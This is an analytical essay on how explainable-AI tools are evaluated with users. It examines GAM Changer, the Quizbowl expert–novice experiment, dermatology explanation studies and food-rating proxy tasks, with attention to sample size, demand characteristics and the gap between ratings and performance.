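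Participants also described how they already dealt with strange curves. One trained many versions of a model with different settings and picked one that was accurate and had sensible curves. Another removed whole features after talking to experts in the field. At a third participant's company, a legal compliance team inspected the model and decided which features could stay. A fourth had written a program that smoothed the curves and removed the effect of missing values.

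Researchers could use these workarounds as the baseline that the GAM Coach study lacked. A later experiment could ask data scientists to fix the same model with the editor and with their usual method.

One participant wanted to use the edit history as a reference when writing the documents that auditors review. Several others wanted to show the curves to colleagues who don't build models, such as physicians and marketing staff.

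I would trust these reports, because participants are unlikely to have invented details such as a compliance team out of politeness, and one credible account is enough to show that a practice exists. The reports are much weaker evidence of how common the practice is. Wang and colleagues conclude that data scientists already commonly edit their models by choosing features and tuning settings. All seven participants had seen counterintuitive patterns at work, but people who agree to spend an hour trying an editor for GAMs probably have models they want to edit.

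### One curve, different reasons

The interviews' value is clearest in a disagreement about the debt-to-income ratio, which compares what a person owes with what they earn. In the loan model, the score for repaying on time rose as the ratio went from 0% to 3%, stayed level up to 8%, and then fell as the ratio increased to 40%. The fall makes sense, but the rise is odd because it means that people with no debt score worse than people with a little. The task list included a suggestion to raise the scores at the low end.

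Five of the seven said that the rise made sense because people with almost no debt may have little experience of repaying loans. Two of them still flattened it by raising the low end to the level of the plateau. One wanted the curve to run in a single direction and thought that other features, such as the number of open accounts, would account for inexperience. The other said, "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt."

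In a log, these two participants would appear to agree. But if the lender later dropped the number of open accounts from the model, the one who relied on that feature would have a reason to undo the edit, while the one who objected to punishing people without debt would not. The tool's history wouldn't show this difference unless they had added their reasons, because its automatic notes describe only the edit.

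Two others did not follow the suggestion. One was uncomfortable with raising the scores and would have asked finance experts first. The other kept the rise and smoothed only some small bumps, which they attributed to overfitting (the model learning quirks of its training data).

### Comparing the ratings

Both studies asked participants to rate the tool on 7-point scales. The averages were:

| Rated from 1 to 7 | GAM Changer, 7 data scientists | GAM Coach, 41 crowdworkers |
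|---|---|---|
| Easy to use | 6.14 | 5.02 |
| Easy to understand | 5.86 | 4.90 |
| Enjoyable to use | 7.00 | 5.07 |

GAM Changer scored about one point higher on the first two questions and almost two points higher on enjoyment. At least four differences between the studies could each explain this gap, so it doesn't show that GAM Changer is the better design or that experts appreciate explanation tools more than lay people do.

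GAM Changer and GAM Coach have different purposes. Data scientists used GAM Changer to edit curves of a kind they already knew. Wang and colleagues tested GAM Coach, which contained many financial terms, with crowdworkers. One participant still wasn't sure what credit utilisation was after reading the tool's explanation.

The data scientists had volunteered to try something related to their work, while the crowdworkers had picked a paid task and rated their familiarity with machine learning at 2.7 out of 5 on average. The gap would probably be wider if the GAM Coach averages included the people who failed its quiz.

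A researcher was on the call throughout the GAM Changer sessions, whereas the crowdworkers had only a video and a web form. The data scientists could ask for help when they got stuck, which makes any tool easier to use, and they filled in the survey after talking about the tool for an hour.

The last difference is sample size. The seven ratings behind the 6.14 average add up to 43. If one person who gave a 7 had given a 4, the average would have been 5.71, and about 40% of the gap in ease of use would have disappeared. For enjoyment, all seven gave the top mark, so the usual formula for a confidence interval, which relies on the spread of the ratings, gives a range of zero width, which can't be right for a sample of seven.

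A better approach is to estimate the share q of all such users who would give the top mark. The chance that seven out of seven do so is q⁷, which falls to 2.5%, the usual cut-off at each end of a 95% interval, when q is about 0.59. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of only 59%, with about four in ten users giving a lower mark. (The Wilson method, which suited the GAM Coach counts, would put the lower limit at 65%.) The same applies to the monotonicity and delete tools, which also got the top mark from everyone.

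### Pleasing the researcher

Demand characteristics are cues that let participants guess what a researcher hopes to find. Participants often act on these guesses, usually to be helpful. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, measured the effect in 450 short interviews in Bangalore. In the first experiment, an interviewer showed 200 men the same video on two identical phones and said that one phone used "my new player". Then she asked which looked better, or whether they looked the same. Of the 144 men who had a preference, 103 chose the phone with her player and 41 chose the other.

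The ratio depended on who was asking whom. It was 5 to 1 when a foreign researcher interviewed rickshaw drivers through a translator. Among students at an elite graduate institute, whose social status was close to the interviewers', it was between 1.7 and 2.3 to 1. In the second experiment, only 1 of 50 students preferred a visibly worse video when nobody claimed it, but 10 of 50 preferred it when the interviewer said it was hers.

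Many participants gave detailed reasons. One student praised the better frame rate of one video, although the two videos were identical. Dell and colleagues think such participants believed what they said. A fluent and specific justification in a think-aloud study therefore doesn't prove that the difference is real.

The data scientists in the GAM Changer study were more like the students than the drivers, so the smaller ratios are the better guide. They had another reason to rate the tool generously, because the study recruited them on the message board of InterpretML, a free library that two of the tool's makers had helped write. The perfect 7.00 for enjoyment is therefore suspect, though the ratios can't be converted into points on a rating scale because nobody showed the data scientists a second tool.

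Novelty may also have raised GAM Changer's ratings. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) gave 48 people pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots that differed only in appearance and in a label, "old" or "new". Up to 77% preferred the one labelled new. The label raised ratings of the search engine by up to 7.1%, or about 0.4 points on an average of 5. That is much less than the gaps in the table, and GAM Coach was new too, so novelty alone probably doesn't explain them.

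The problem remains even without a researcher on the call. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) describes a typing experiment in which people who believed they were testing a research-based keyboard performed better and rated it more highly. It concludes that even fully automated studies are at risk, and the crowdworkers who tried GAM Coach knew they were testing somebody's tool.

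*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites counterevidence from a test by Mummolo and Peterson with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the results. But they studied differences between groups in survey experiments. If everyone is equally polite, the politeness cancels out when researchers subtract one group's answers from the other's. A study with one group and one tool has no comparison group, so any politeness stays in its results.

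Dell and colleagues advise interviewers to distance themselves from the design and to ask for facts rather than opinions. By that standard, the GAM Changer interviews are much better evidence on legal notices and workarounds than on enjoyment of the tool. Two participants declined an edit to the debt-to-income curve that the researchers had suggested, which counts against the idea that participants simply did as they were told.

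### What seven people can reveal

Researchers often defend small samples by saying that a few users are enough to find most of the problems with a tool. The argument rests on a simple formula. If an issue affects a share p of users, one random participant misses it with probability 1 − p, and n participants all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them meets it is therefore

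1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that at least one of seven participants encounters an issue is 1 − 0.7⁷, or 92%, if the issue affects 30% of users, but only 52% if it affects 10%.

| Share of users affected | Chance with 7 participants | Chance with 41 participants | Participants needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 92% | over 99% | 7 |
| 10% | 52% | 99% | 22 |
| 5% | 30% | 88% | 45 |

Seven people are enough to find common issues, but would miss an issue that affects one user in ten about half the time. A seven-person study would have had a 73% chance of including at least one person like the 17% of GAM Coach users who reported strange plans.

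The formula assumes that participants are a random sample of users and that all users are equally likely to meet the issue. Neither assumption holds for GAM Changer. Its users come from different industries, and an issue that affects 30% of those in healthcare had a 51% chance of turning up, because only two participants worked there. The task list also affected which issues came up. It directed participants to the debt-to-income curve, which is partly why the disagreement about that curve came to light, and left less time for curves not on the list.

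Another limitation is that the formula gives only the chance of encountering an issue, which the researcher still has to notice. Interviews are better than logs for this, because a puzzled participant who is thinking aloud will usually say so.

### How many interviews are enough?

Researchers looking for themes rather than faults usually aim for saturation, the point where further interviews bring nothing new. The best-known figure comes from Guest, Bunce and Johnson, who analysed 60 interviews and found that they had reached saturation by the twelfth. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* notes their caveat that their interviewees were fairly alike and their aims focused. It also cites a study that needed 17 interviews and another, across several sites and cultures, that needed 20 to 40. Hennink and Kaiser reviewed tests of saturation in 2022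 and found that most studies reached it within 9 to 17 interviews, again mostly with similar people and narrow questions.

These figures differ mainly because some themes are rarer than others. Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, found in simulations that the required sample size depends more on how likely each theme is to come up than on the number of themes. The formula above gives the same result. Suppose ten themes each come up independently in 30% of interviews. Researchers then need 13 interviews for a 90% chance of hearing all ten, or 15 interviews if there are twenty such themes. If the ten themes each come up in only 10% of interviews, they need 44.

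Some researchers reject this idea, including the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, whose method of thematic analysis is widely used. They argue that researchers create themes by interpreting what people say, rather than finding them ready-made in the transcripts. A new interview or a fresh reading can always suggest another theme, so no number of interviews guarantees a complete set. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* describes a milder alternative called information power, which holds that a study needs fewer participants if its aim is narrow, its participants are well suited to the question and the conversations are rich.

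Braun and Clarke seem right about interpretations, such as what participants mean by a fair model. But whether a company has a legal team that vets features is a fact, and it makes sense to count how often new facts of this kind still turn up.

Seven interviews is fewer than any of the figures above. Information power offers the best defence of the GAM Changer study, since the participants all built GAMs and talked for an hour with the tool in front of them. But Wang and colleagues stress that the seven differed widely on when and how to edit a model, so an eighth might well have brought another view. One thought it more "objective" to retrain a model than to edit it by hand, another worried that people could add any relationship they liked, and two found editing natural.

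The researchers could use their existing recordings to check whether seven interviews were enough. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) proposes comparing the number of new themes in the latest interviews with the number in an initial set. Seven would look adequate if the first four interviews produced 20 themes and the last two added one, but not if the last two added six.

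### Expert studies in 2025 and 2026

Small expert studies are still common, but some now include a comparison. For example, ExCritique is a tool for checking explanations that AI models write when they answer questions about images. Other software has already scored each explanation for quality, and ExCritique lets users filter thousands of them by score and see how each was scored. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) first interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners about their needs. Then they recruited 16 people with experience in machine learning, 12 of them PhD students, and had each one work for ten minutes with ExCritique and ten with a spreadsheet-like page that held the same information. Half of the sessions started with each interface, and the researchers gave both neutral names.

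Participants flagged an average of 2.44 possible problems with ExCritique and 1.69 with the spreadsheet. The difference of 0.75 is only just distinguishable from zero (95% interval 0.04 to 1.47). Nobody checked whether the problems were real. Hossain and colleagues predict that the advantage will grow as people get used to the tool, but a single ten-minute trial can't test that.

On the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored out of 100, ExCritique got 69.7, slightly above the usually quoted average of 68. The spreadsheet got 72.5, though the difference is small enough to be chance. A GAM Changer study with the same design could have shown whether data scientists would rate their usual methods below the 6.14 they gave GAM Changer for ease of use.

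Neutral names remove one of the cues that Dell and colleagues warn about, but participants could probably still guess which of the two interfaces the researchers had built.

Another approach is to have outsiders judge what the experts find. ParcoursVis, which French researchers developed with emergency departments in Paris, displays the paths of millions of patients through the health system. It isn't an explanation tool, but its developers faced the same difficulty with busy experts. In a first round with a handful of doctors, analysts and researchers, everyone found it engaging, and one doctor compared it to a video game. In *Understanding Expert Exploration in EHR Visualization Tools*, Assor and Fekete (2025) plan a next round in which 5 to 10 emergency staff will explore the data and say what they notice. Independent clinicians will then assess whether each observation is valid, relevant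 and useful. Wang and colleagues could test GAM Changer similarly by showing the edited debt-to-income curves to lenders who don't know who edited them or why.

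## One interface logged with experts and with novices: the Quizbowl experiment

The ratings of GAM Changer and GAM Coach are hard to compare because the tool, task, participants and setting all differed. In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019) kept most of these the same. They had trivia experts and crowdworkers play a quiz game with the same computer teammate, and logged both groups the same way. Players couldn't question the model as GAM Coach users could, but the software switched its explanations on and off at random, which gave the experiment the comparison condition that the GAM Coach study lacked.

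### The game and the three aids

In Quizbowl, which thousands of students play each year, players hear or read a question one word at a time. The clues go from obscure to easy, so the players who know the most can answer first. Anyone can buzz to interrupt the question and answer it. A player earns ten points for the first correct answer and loses five for a wrong one.

A player therefore gains points on average by buzzing if their chance p of being right satisfies 10p − 5(1 − p) > 0, or p > 1/3. At 50%, the average gain is 2.5 points. Waiting for an easier clue might raise the chance to 80% and the average gain to 7 points, but an opponent might buzz first.

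The computer teammate searched Wikipedia and old Quizbowl questions for the text that best matched the words shown so far, and proposed the subject of that text as the answer. It updated its guesses every four words. The human decided when to buzz and then had eight seconds to answer.

Players could get three aids. The first was a list of the computer's ten best guesses with their scores. For a question about the Congo River, "Congo River" scored 0.1987 and "Zambezi" came second with 0.1121. These scores aren't probabilities, but a large gap between the top two usually means that the top guess is a confident one. The second aid was evidence, passages from the texts that the computer had matched to the question. The third was highlighting, which marked the words in the question that had led to the match, and also marked them in the evidence if it was on the screen.

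### Players and design

Feng and Boyd-Graber collected 160 questions that the Quizbowl community had not seen. They recruited 40 Quizbowl enthusiasts through an online forum and 40 novices through Mechanical Turk. The enthusiasts were experts in trivia, but how much they knew about machine learning is unknown, because the researchers collected nothing about the players except an optional email address.

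Each of the three aids could be on or off, which gave eight combinations, including one with no aids. For each player and question, the software drew a combination at random, favouring those the player had seen least. Each player could therefore serve as their own control, which is valuable because players' skill varies so much.

After dropping people who had answered very few questions, the researchers had 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices. Novices usually stopped after the 20 required questions. Seven experts answered all 160, giving 1,120 answers, or 56% of the expert data. The expert results therefore depend heavily on these very keen participants.

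### What the regression measures

Whether an answer is right depends on the player, the question and how much of the question the player has seen, as well as on the aids. To separate these influences, Feng and Boyd-Graber used a regression, a formula that predicts an outcome by adding up a number for each influence. Their formula had a number for each player's skill, each question's difficulty, each of the eight combinations of aids and the point at which the player buzzed. For experts, it also included the number of active players and the accuracy of the best of them. They fitted the numbers separately for experts and novices so that the predictions matched the real results as closely as possible.

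A positive number for an aid doesn't mean that players answered more questions correctly with it, because the regression takes the buzzing point into account. In an invented example, a novice without aids buzzes after 80% of the question and is right 60% of the time, while the same novice with highlights buzzes halfway through and is right 55% of the time. Someone without aids who buzzed halfway through might be right only 40% of the time, so the highlights get a positive number even though the novice answers fewer questions correctly with them. This measure suits competitive Quizbowl, where speed matters.

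The estimates for novices are also imprecise. The formula has 199 parameters for novices and only 600 answers to fit them to. Each combination of aids appeared in about 75 novice answers. If novices were right about half the time, a simple comparison of two combinations would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. For experts, with about 248 answers per combination, it would be about 9 points.

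### Results for experts and novices

Highlights and evidence each helped both groups, while the list of guesses was less useful. Highlights were the single aid that helped experts most, and adding evidence helped them further. Novices benefited most from evidence, with no further gain from adding highlights. Novices also did worse with guesses and evidence together than the separate effects of the two would suggest. Feng and Boyd-Graber think that novices may have had too much to read, whereas experts probably know when it is safe to look away from the question.

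The best aid differed between experts and novices, but given the margins of error, that difference may be due to chance. The researchers could test this by fitting one formula to both groups and checking whether the effect of each aid differs between them.

Without aids, novices buzzed much later than experts. With aids, they buzzed at about the same point as experts but were less accurate. Highlights sped up buzzing the most in both groups. Both groups gave more correct answers early on, but only the novices became significantly more aggressive. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much, and that experts were better at ignoring its bad suggestions.

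Experts sometimes ignored the computer's good suggestions too. One question described a book with a preface titled "Ad Lectorem", and the computer correctly guessed Copernicus. Its evidence was a sentence explaining that the preface to Copernicus's book was not by him. Three experts saw this and gave other answers, possibly because the "not" confused them. In contrast, on a question about Thoreau's essay *Civil Disobedience*, the three experts who saw the evidence answered correctly before the halfway point, while no expert without it did so before 72% of the question had appeared.

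### Conclusions from one group alone

If the researchers had recruited only crowdworkers or only enthusiasts, they would probably have given designers different advice:

| | Crowdworkers only | Quizbowl enthusiasts only |
|---|---|---|
| Best single aid for accuracy | Evidence | Highlights |
| Highlights and evidence together | No extra gain | Extra gain |
| Buzzing with aids | Much earlier, with more correct early answers | Little more aggressive, with more correct early answers |
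| Likely advice | Show the evidence and keep the screen simple | Show highlights and evidence together |

A study of crowdworkers alone might also have missed the trust problem, because their earlier buzzes and more correct early answers look like success. Their overconfidence shows only in comparison with experts who buzzed at the same point and were right more often. A study of enthusiasts alone would have found little sign of excessive trust, and its designers might have released the tool to the public without worrying about it.

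### Competition and pay

Experts also competed against each other, as in a real match, while each novice played alone with the computer. Feng and Boyd-Graber thought the game was taxing enough for novices without opponents. The regression accounts for differences in the strength of the competition between expert answers, but it can't show how the same experts would have played alone.

Experts in a match risked losing the question by waiting, so competition probably led them to buzz earlier. It also left them less time to read the evidence. Their smaller response to the aids may therefore be partly due to the match rather than their knowledge. The log may also contain fewer late answers from slower experts, who could lose their chance when someone else answered first.

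Novices may have buzzed early to finish the task sooner. Without opponents, they earned no extra points for doing so. But they had to answer 20 questions and finish with a positive score, which takes only seven correct answers (7 × 10 − 13 × 5 = 5). A crowdworker in a hurry has a good reason to accept a plausible guess halfway through a question instead of waiting for the rest. In the log, this would look like excessive trust in the computer.

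The two groups also differed in smaller ways. The average expert answered 66 questions and so had more practice with the aids. The interface resembled Protobowl, a website where many Quizbowl players train.

The researchers could have separated these explanations by asking some experts to play alone under the novices' rules. If those experts also buzzed earlier with aids, the rules would be a likely cause. The researchers could also have given some crowdworkers a bonus for each correct answer, to see whether those workers waited longer to buzz.

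### Whether players used the aids

Because the software chose the aids at random, the experiment can show the effect of displaying an aid. Feng and Boyd-Graber are therefore too modest when they write that they can't infer causality from correlation. But the software recorded which aids were on the screen and not whether the player looked at them, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from players using them. If displaying evidence had not helped a group, the players might have read it and found it useless, or never looked at it.

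The researchers suggest using an eye tracker. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, used one with dermatologists who were given AI explanations. A cheaper option would be to hide each panel until the player presses a key, so the log shows when they opened it, but pressing keys takes time in a fast game. An interview after the game could also have helped, and a later study of three fraud analysts combined interviews with measured decisions.

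Another way to measure excessive trust is to record what people think before they see the AI's advice. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people to name the bird in a photo, then showed them an AI's answer and explanation and asked again. For each person, this measures how often they switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right, and how often they keep their own answer when they were right and it was wrong. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. This captures excessive trust directly, while Feng and Boyd-Graber could only infer it from early buzzes. The two measures still don't show whether the person followed the explanation or just the answer.

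Morrison and colleagues also had a better way of finding experts. They first tested all participants on six birds and used the scores to sort them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Both groups then did the same task under the same rules. But the researchers had recruited mainly people with some knowledge of birds, so their non-experts were more like keen beginners than the general public.

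### The same explanations for the public and for physicians

The largest recent comparison of lay people and experts is in medicine. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed both groups an AI's diagnosis in one of four forms. Some people saw only the diagnosis and the AI's confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the important parts of the image, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images.

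The 623 lay participants had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each judged 12 images, and the AI was right about ten of them. With its help, their accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, mostly because they recognised more of the harmless moles. The written explanations raised accuracy the most, but also did the most damage when the AI was wrong:

| Change in lay accuracy (percentage points) | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
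|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The overall ranking depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with the diagnosis alone, written explanations add 4.8 points when the AI is right and cost 6.5 more when it is wrong. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, they are better overall when

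4.8a > 6.5(1 − a)

which means a above about 58%. The AI in the study was right 83% of the time. The calculation assumes that people would follow a less accurate AI just as readily, and that all errors are equally bad, although missing a melanoma is much worse than worrying about a mole.

The experts were 153 primary care physicians. Their task was harder because they had to name up to three possible skin diseases without a list of options. Their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Of the four forms of advice, the diagnosis without an explanation helped them most. As in Quizbowl, the recommended design would have depended on which group was studied. But the ranking of the four forms is much less certain for physicians, because there were only about 19 in each of eight conditions (each form came either before or after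 the participant's own decision).

Xu and colleagues report that the physicians resisted the AI's mistakes, but some of this resilience may come from the difficulty of the task. Bad advice could lower accuracy much more for lay people, who were right about 70% of the time, than for physicians, who were right 11.5% of the time. Xu and colleagues say that the two studies aren't directly comparable.

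That is why they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the experienced doctors did, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia's biomedical informatics department. Because the task was the same, this is better evidence that experience protects people. But it didn't protect the physicians completely. Like the lay participants, they did worse on the AI's mistakes when they saw its advice before making up their own minds.

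Researchers often change the task along with the participants because experts are scarce. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin diseases, while lay people played blackjack. The researchers divided the doctors into two groups and the lay people into eight, and tested some explanations only with lay people. This design makes good use of the doctors' time, but any difference between the two studies could come from the task.

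### Who gains more?

Other comparisons of experts and novices give different results. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, finds that experts usually gain more from explanations than novices, whereas in Quizbowl the aids changed experts' accuracy less than novices'. In *Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me* (2021), visual hints helped people with very different levels of skill recognise birds they had not recognised before. The study drew its 50 participants from the worst, medium and best scorers.

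Studies also disagree about which forms of explanation suit experts and lay users. *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) found that experts understood textual explanations better than graphs, while non-experts did about equally well with both. An earlier study by Szymanski and colleagues found that lay users did better with text than with visual explanations. Ziadeh and Knoche found similar disagreement among studies on whether domain experts follow wrong AI advice, and partly blame poor task descriptions and too little testing with the intended users.

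One reason for the disagreement may be that expertise varies from question to question. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) recruited only lay people and asked whether they were familiar with each problem. Those who knew how to solve it were most accurate when they saw the AI's solution without an explanation. Those who had no idea did better when they also saw the AI's reasoning, a summary of it, or arguments for and against the answer. Familiarity was self-reported, so it may be inaccurate. Still, the same could apply to Quizbowl, where a player may know opera well and chemistry badly. The regression can't detect this because it gives each player one number for skill, but the researchers could rerun it with a separate number for each subject.

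### Interviews with both groups: IXAII

Researchers can also interview experts and lay people about one interface. Speckmann, Nadj and Janiesch (2025) did this in *IXAII* with a tool that combines four ways of explaining a prediction. LIME and SHAP score each input feature's share in the prediction, Anchors gives an if-then rule, and DiCE shows changed inputs that would lead to another prediction. Users can switch between these, choose text, tables or charts, and pick a view meant for one of five audiences, such as developers or regulators.

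The researchers interviewed seven unpaid participants, three experts and four lay users, online for one to two hours each. The experts had doctorates in information systems and four to eight years of experience with machine learning, while the lay users had at most one year. All seven used the same tool, which explained a model trained on a small, well-known dataset of iris flowers with four measurements per plant.

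Two of the experts asked for more ways to explore the data, such as detailed histograms, which they said developers would need. The lay users talked more about navigation, and one said that the guide and the plain names of the explanation types "make it very easy to find one's way around".

One expert thought that lay users would need more context to understand the tool fully. But a lay user with no prior knowledge reported answering most of the exercise questions without help. Interviewing only experts would have left this prediction unchecked. One lay user's report can't refute it, particularly since all four lay users were between 25 and 30 and had volunteered for a long interview about AI. Speckmann and colleagues could have reported how many exercise questions each of the seven participants got right, with and without the guide.

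The experts in the IXAII study understood machine learning, but nobody was an expert on irises, so the interviews can't show what domain knowledge adds. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) had a better setting for this, interviewing users of Merlin, a bird identification app with over a million downloads, about mock-up explanations of its answers. Merlin's users range from beginners to serious birders and also vary in how much they know about AI, so researchers can study the two kinds of knowledge separately. They also use the app for their own purposes, whereas nobody in the IXAII study needed to identify an iris.

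## Two online experiments and a think-aloud study of one food-rating assistant

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, varied what people did with nearly the same tool, whereas the Quizbowl experiment compared two kinds of player in the same game. Their two online experiments and small think-aloud study all involved lay people, and the explanation most people preferred changed from one study to another.

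### The assistant and its explanations

The tool was a mock-up of an AI that judges how fatty a meal is. Each screen showed a photo of a plate of food and a question with two possible answers, such as whether fat makes up at least 30% of the nutrients on the plate. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to 24 questions. Six were wrong, always at the same points in the sequence, which made the assistant 75% accurate.

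The assistant gave two kinds of explanation. The example-based kind showed four photos of meals with known fat content that the AI supposedly classed as similar. Buçinca and colleagues call this "inductive" because the user has to infer a general pattern from particular cases. The other kind listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. They call this "deductive" because the user goes from general facts about ingredients to a particular plate. A careful user could spot mistakes in both. In one case the AI had misidentified churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, so the four photos showed the wrong dish. In another it listed avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

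Users couldn't change the plate, ask what would alter the answer or request another explanation, so the assistant is much less interactive than GAM Coach. The results apply to interactive tools mainly where users also choose whether to study an explanation or skip it.

### Predicting the AI's answer

The first experiment used forward simulation, a proxy task that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe. Participants saw a plate of food, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. The researchers recruited 200 people on Mechanical Turk, paid them $2 for about seven minutes, and kept 183 after excluding those who failed attention checks, such as a question about the colour of the sky. Each remaining participant answered 12 questions with each kind of explanation.

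Most participants (62%) said they would rather use the AI with examples to judge food. Most also trusted it more (58%) and said that the ingredient lists took more thought (61%). But participants predicted the AI's answers equally well with examples and with ingredient lists, getting 64% right.

Participants knew the true fat content, and the AI was right three times out of four, so they could have scored about 75%, rather than the 64% they did score, by ignoring the explanations and always predicting the true answer. When the explanation contained a mistake, they predicted the AI's answer only about 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. They also judged about half of the mistaken examples and ingredients to be appropriate.

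### Making the decision

In the second experiment, other Mechanical Turk workers saw the same plates without the true fat content and decided for themselves whether the meal was over the limit. Of the 102 people the researchers kept, 18 worked without AI, 19 saw only the AI's answer, and 65 saw its answer with an explanation, which used examples half of the time and ingredient lists the other half.

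This time 63% of the 65 workers preferred the ingredient lists, 65% trusted the AI more when it showed them, and 68% found it more helpful. The share preferring examples was thus 37%, compared with 62% in the other experiment, a difference of 25 points (95% interval about 11 to 39). Chance is an unlikely explanation, particularly since the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. However, they did not assign workers to the two tasks at random, and the decision task paid $5 rather than $2, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

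Participants preferred the lists but caught more of the AI's mistakes with the examples. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with examples and 48% with lists. Each question had two possible answers, so with lists they followed the AI's mistakes about half the time. Each person saw only three mistakes with each kind of explanation, so each percentage comes from about 195 answers. The result is still fairly good evidence, because the analysis compared each person's results across the two kinds of explanation.

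When the AI was right, accuracy was 78% with examples and 81% with lists, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the AI was usually right, overall accuracy was similar, at about 74% with examples and 73% with lists. If these figures held for other assistants, examples would be better for those that are right less than about 83% of the time, and lists would be better for more accurate ones.

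The evidence that explanations helped at all is weaker. People who saw them were right 74% of the time, against 68% for those who saw only the AI's answer (p = 0.02). But the test treated all 2,016 answers as independent, although they came from only 84 people, 19 of whom had no explanations. The result is therefore less certain than the p-value suggests. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, found a difference in the same direction, with AI improving people's performance more in studies where they saw explanations. Those studies differ in many other ways, so the explanations may not be the cause.

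The 74% is also no better than the assistant would have scored alone. Without AI, participants got 46% right, no better than guessing, so they had little knowledge of their own to add. But they could notice that a photo or an ingredient didn't match the plate.

### Do proxy tasks predict real decisions?

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that results from proxy tasks may not predict results from real ones. Their evidence is strong for preferences, since a designer who had run only the prediction task would have expected users to like the examples. It is weaker for performance, because neither experiment found a difference in overall accuracy between the two explanations. However, the proxy task did not predict the 15-point gap on the AI's mistakes, and catching mistakes is a large part of what explanations are for.

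Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to people avoiding mental effort when they can. The prediction task makes people attend to the explanation, so they prefer the examples, which are easier to use. In the decision task, people can simply accept the AI's answer, and the researchers suspect that many did so when the lists seemed like too much work. They also suspect that the effort of reading a list may have made the AI seem more competent.

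This is plausible, but nobody measured what participants read. The low scores in the prediction task suggest that people often used the explanations badly even when using them was the whole task. Low stakes may matter too, since workers on the decision task earned $5 whether or not they overruled the AI, and none of them had to eat the meal. People with more at stake might study the explanations more closely, so the "actual" task still differs from real life.

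Researchers still use prediction tasks. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares two kinds of explanation by asking people to predict an AI's output and to change an input so that the output changes. The best defence of these tasks is in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, which treats prediction as a minimal requirement because explanations that can't help people predict an AI in a controlled setting are unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. It grants that success at prediction may not carry over to decisions made with the AI. Prediction tasks are therefore reasonable for ruling out bad explanations but poor for choosing between two that pass. Ruling out bad explanations this way requires a group that predicts without explanations, which the food experiment lacked.

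Some researchers now replace the people in prediction tasks with language models, which are cheaper. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanations. A person in the food experiment could have done the same by always predicting the true answer.

### Ratings and results

On average, the 65 people in the decision experiment trusted and preferred the explanation with which they caught fewer mistakes. Later studies of lay users have mostly also found that ratings predict performance poorly, though each tests something slightly different.

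In the most direct test, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Shymanski, Brue and Sen asked 189 people recruited through Prolific to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. After each of ten practice cases, all participants saw the right answer. One group also got a useful explanation, another got a placebo explanation that only restated what they already knew, and the third got no explanation. Everyone then did ten more cases without help.

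The people who had seen useful explanations made smaller errors than the placebo group (p = 0.0025), but their advantage over people with no explanations could be due to chance (p = 0.07). They earned larger bonuses than either other group, yet rated their explanations no more satisfying than the placebo group rated theirs. Because the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, the study is better evidence about how people rate explanations than about any explanation method.

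Their earlier chess study, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), found a similar result with Mechanical Turk workers. The placebo explanation for one puzzle was "This move is the most advantageous", while the useful one said that the move attacked the king and rook at once. Players did better on later puzzles after useful explanations, but the survey ratings did not distinguish useful explanations from placebos. Players' ratings of their own chess skill didn't correspond to their results either.

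Explanations can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered hard questions alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with an explanation as well. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% with the prediction and 48.8% with the explanation added, but the explanations made them more confident. The study had about 27 participants, judging by its test statistics, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

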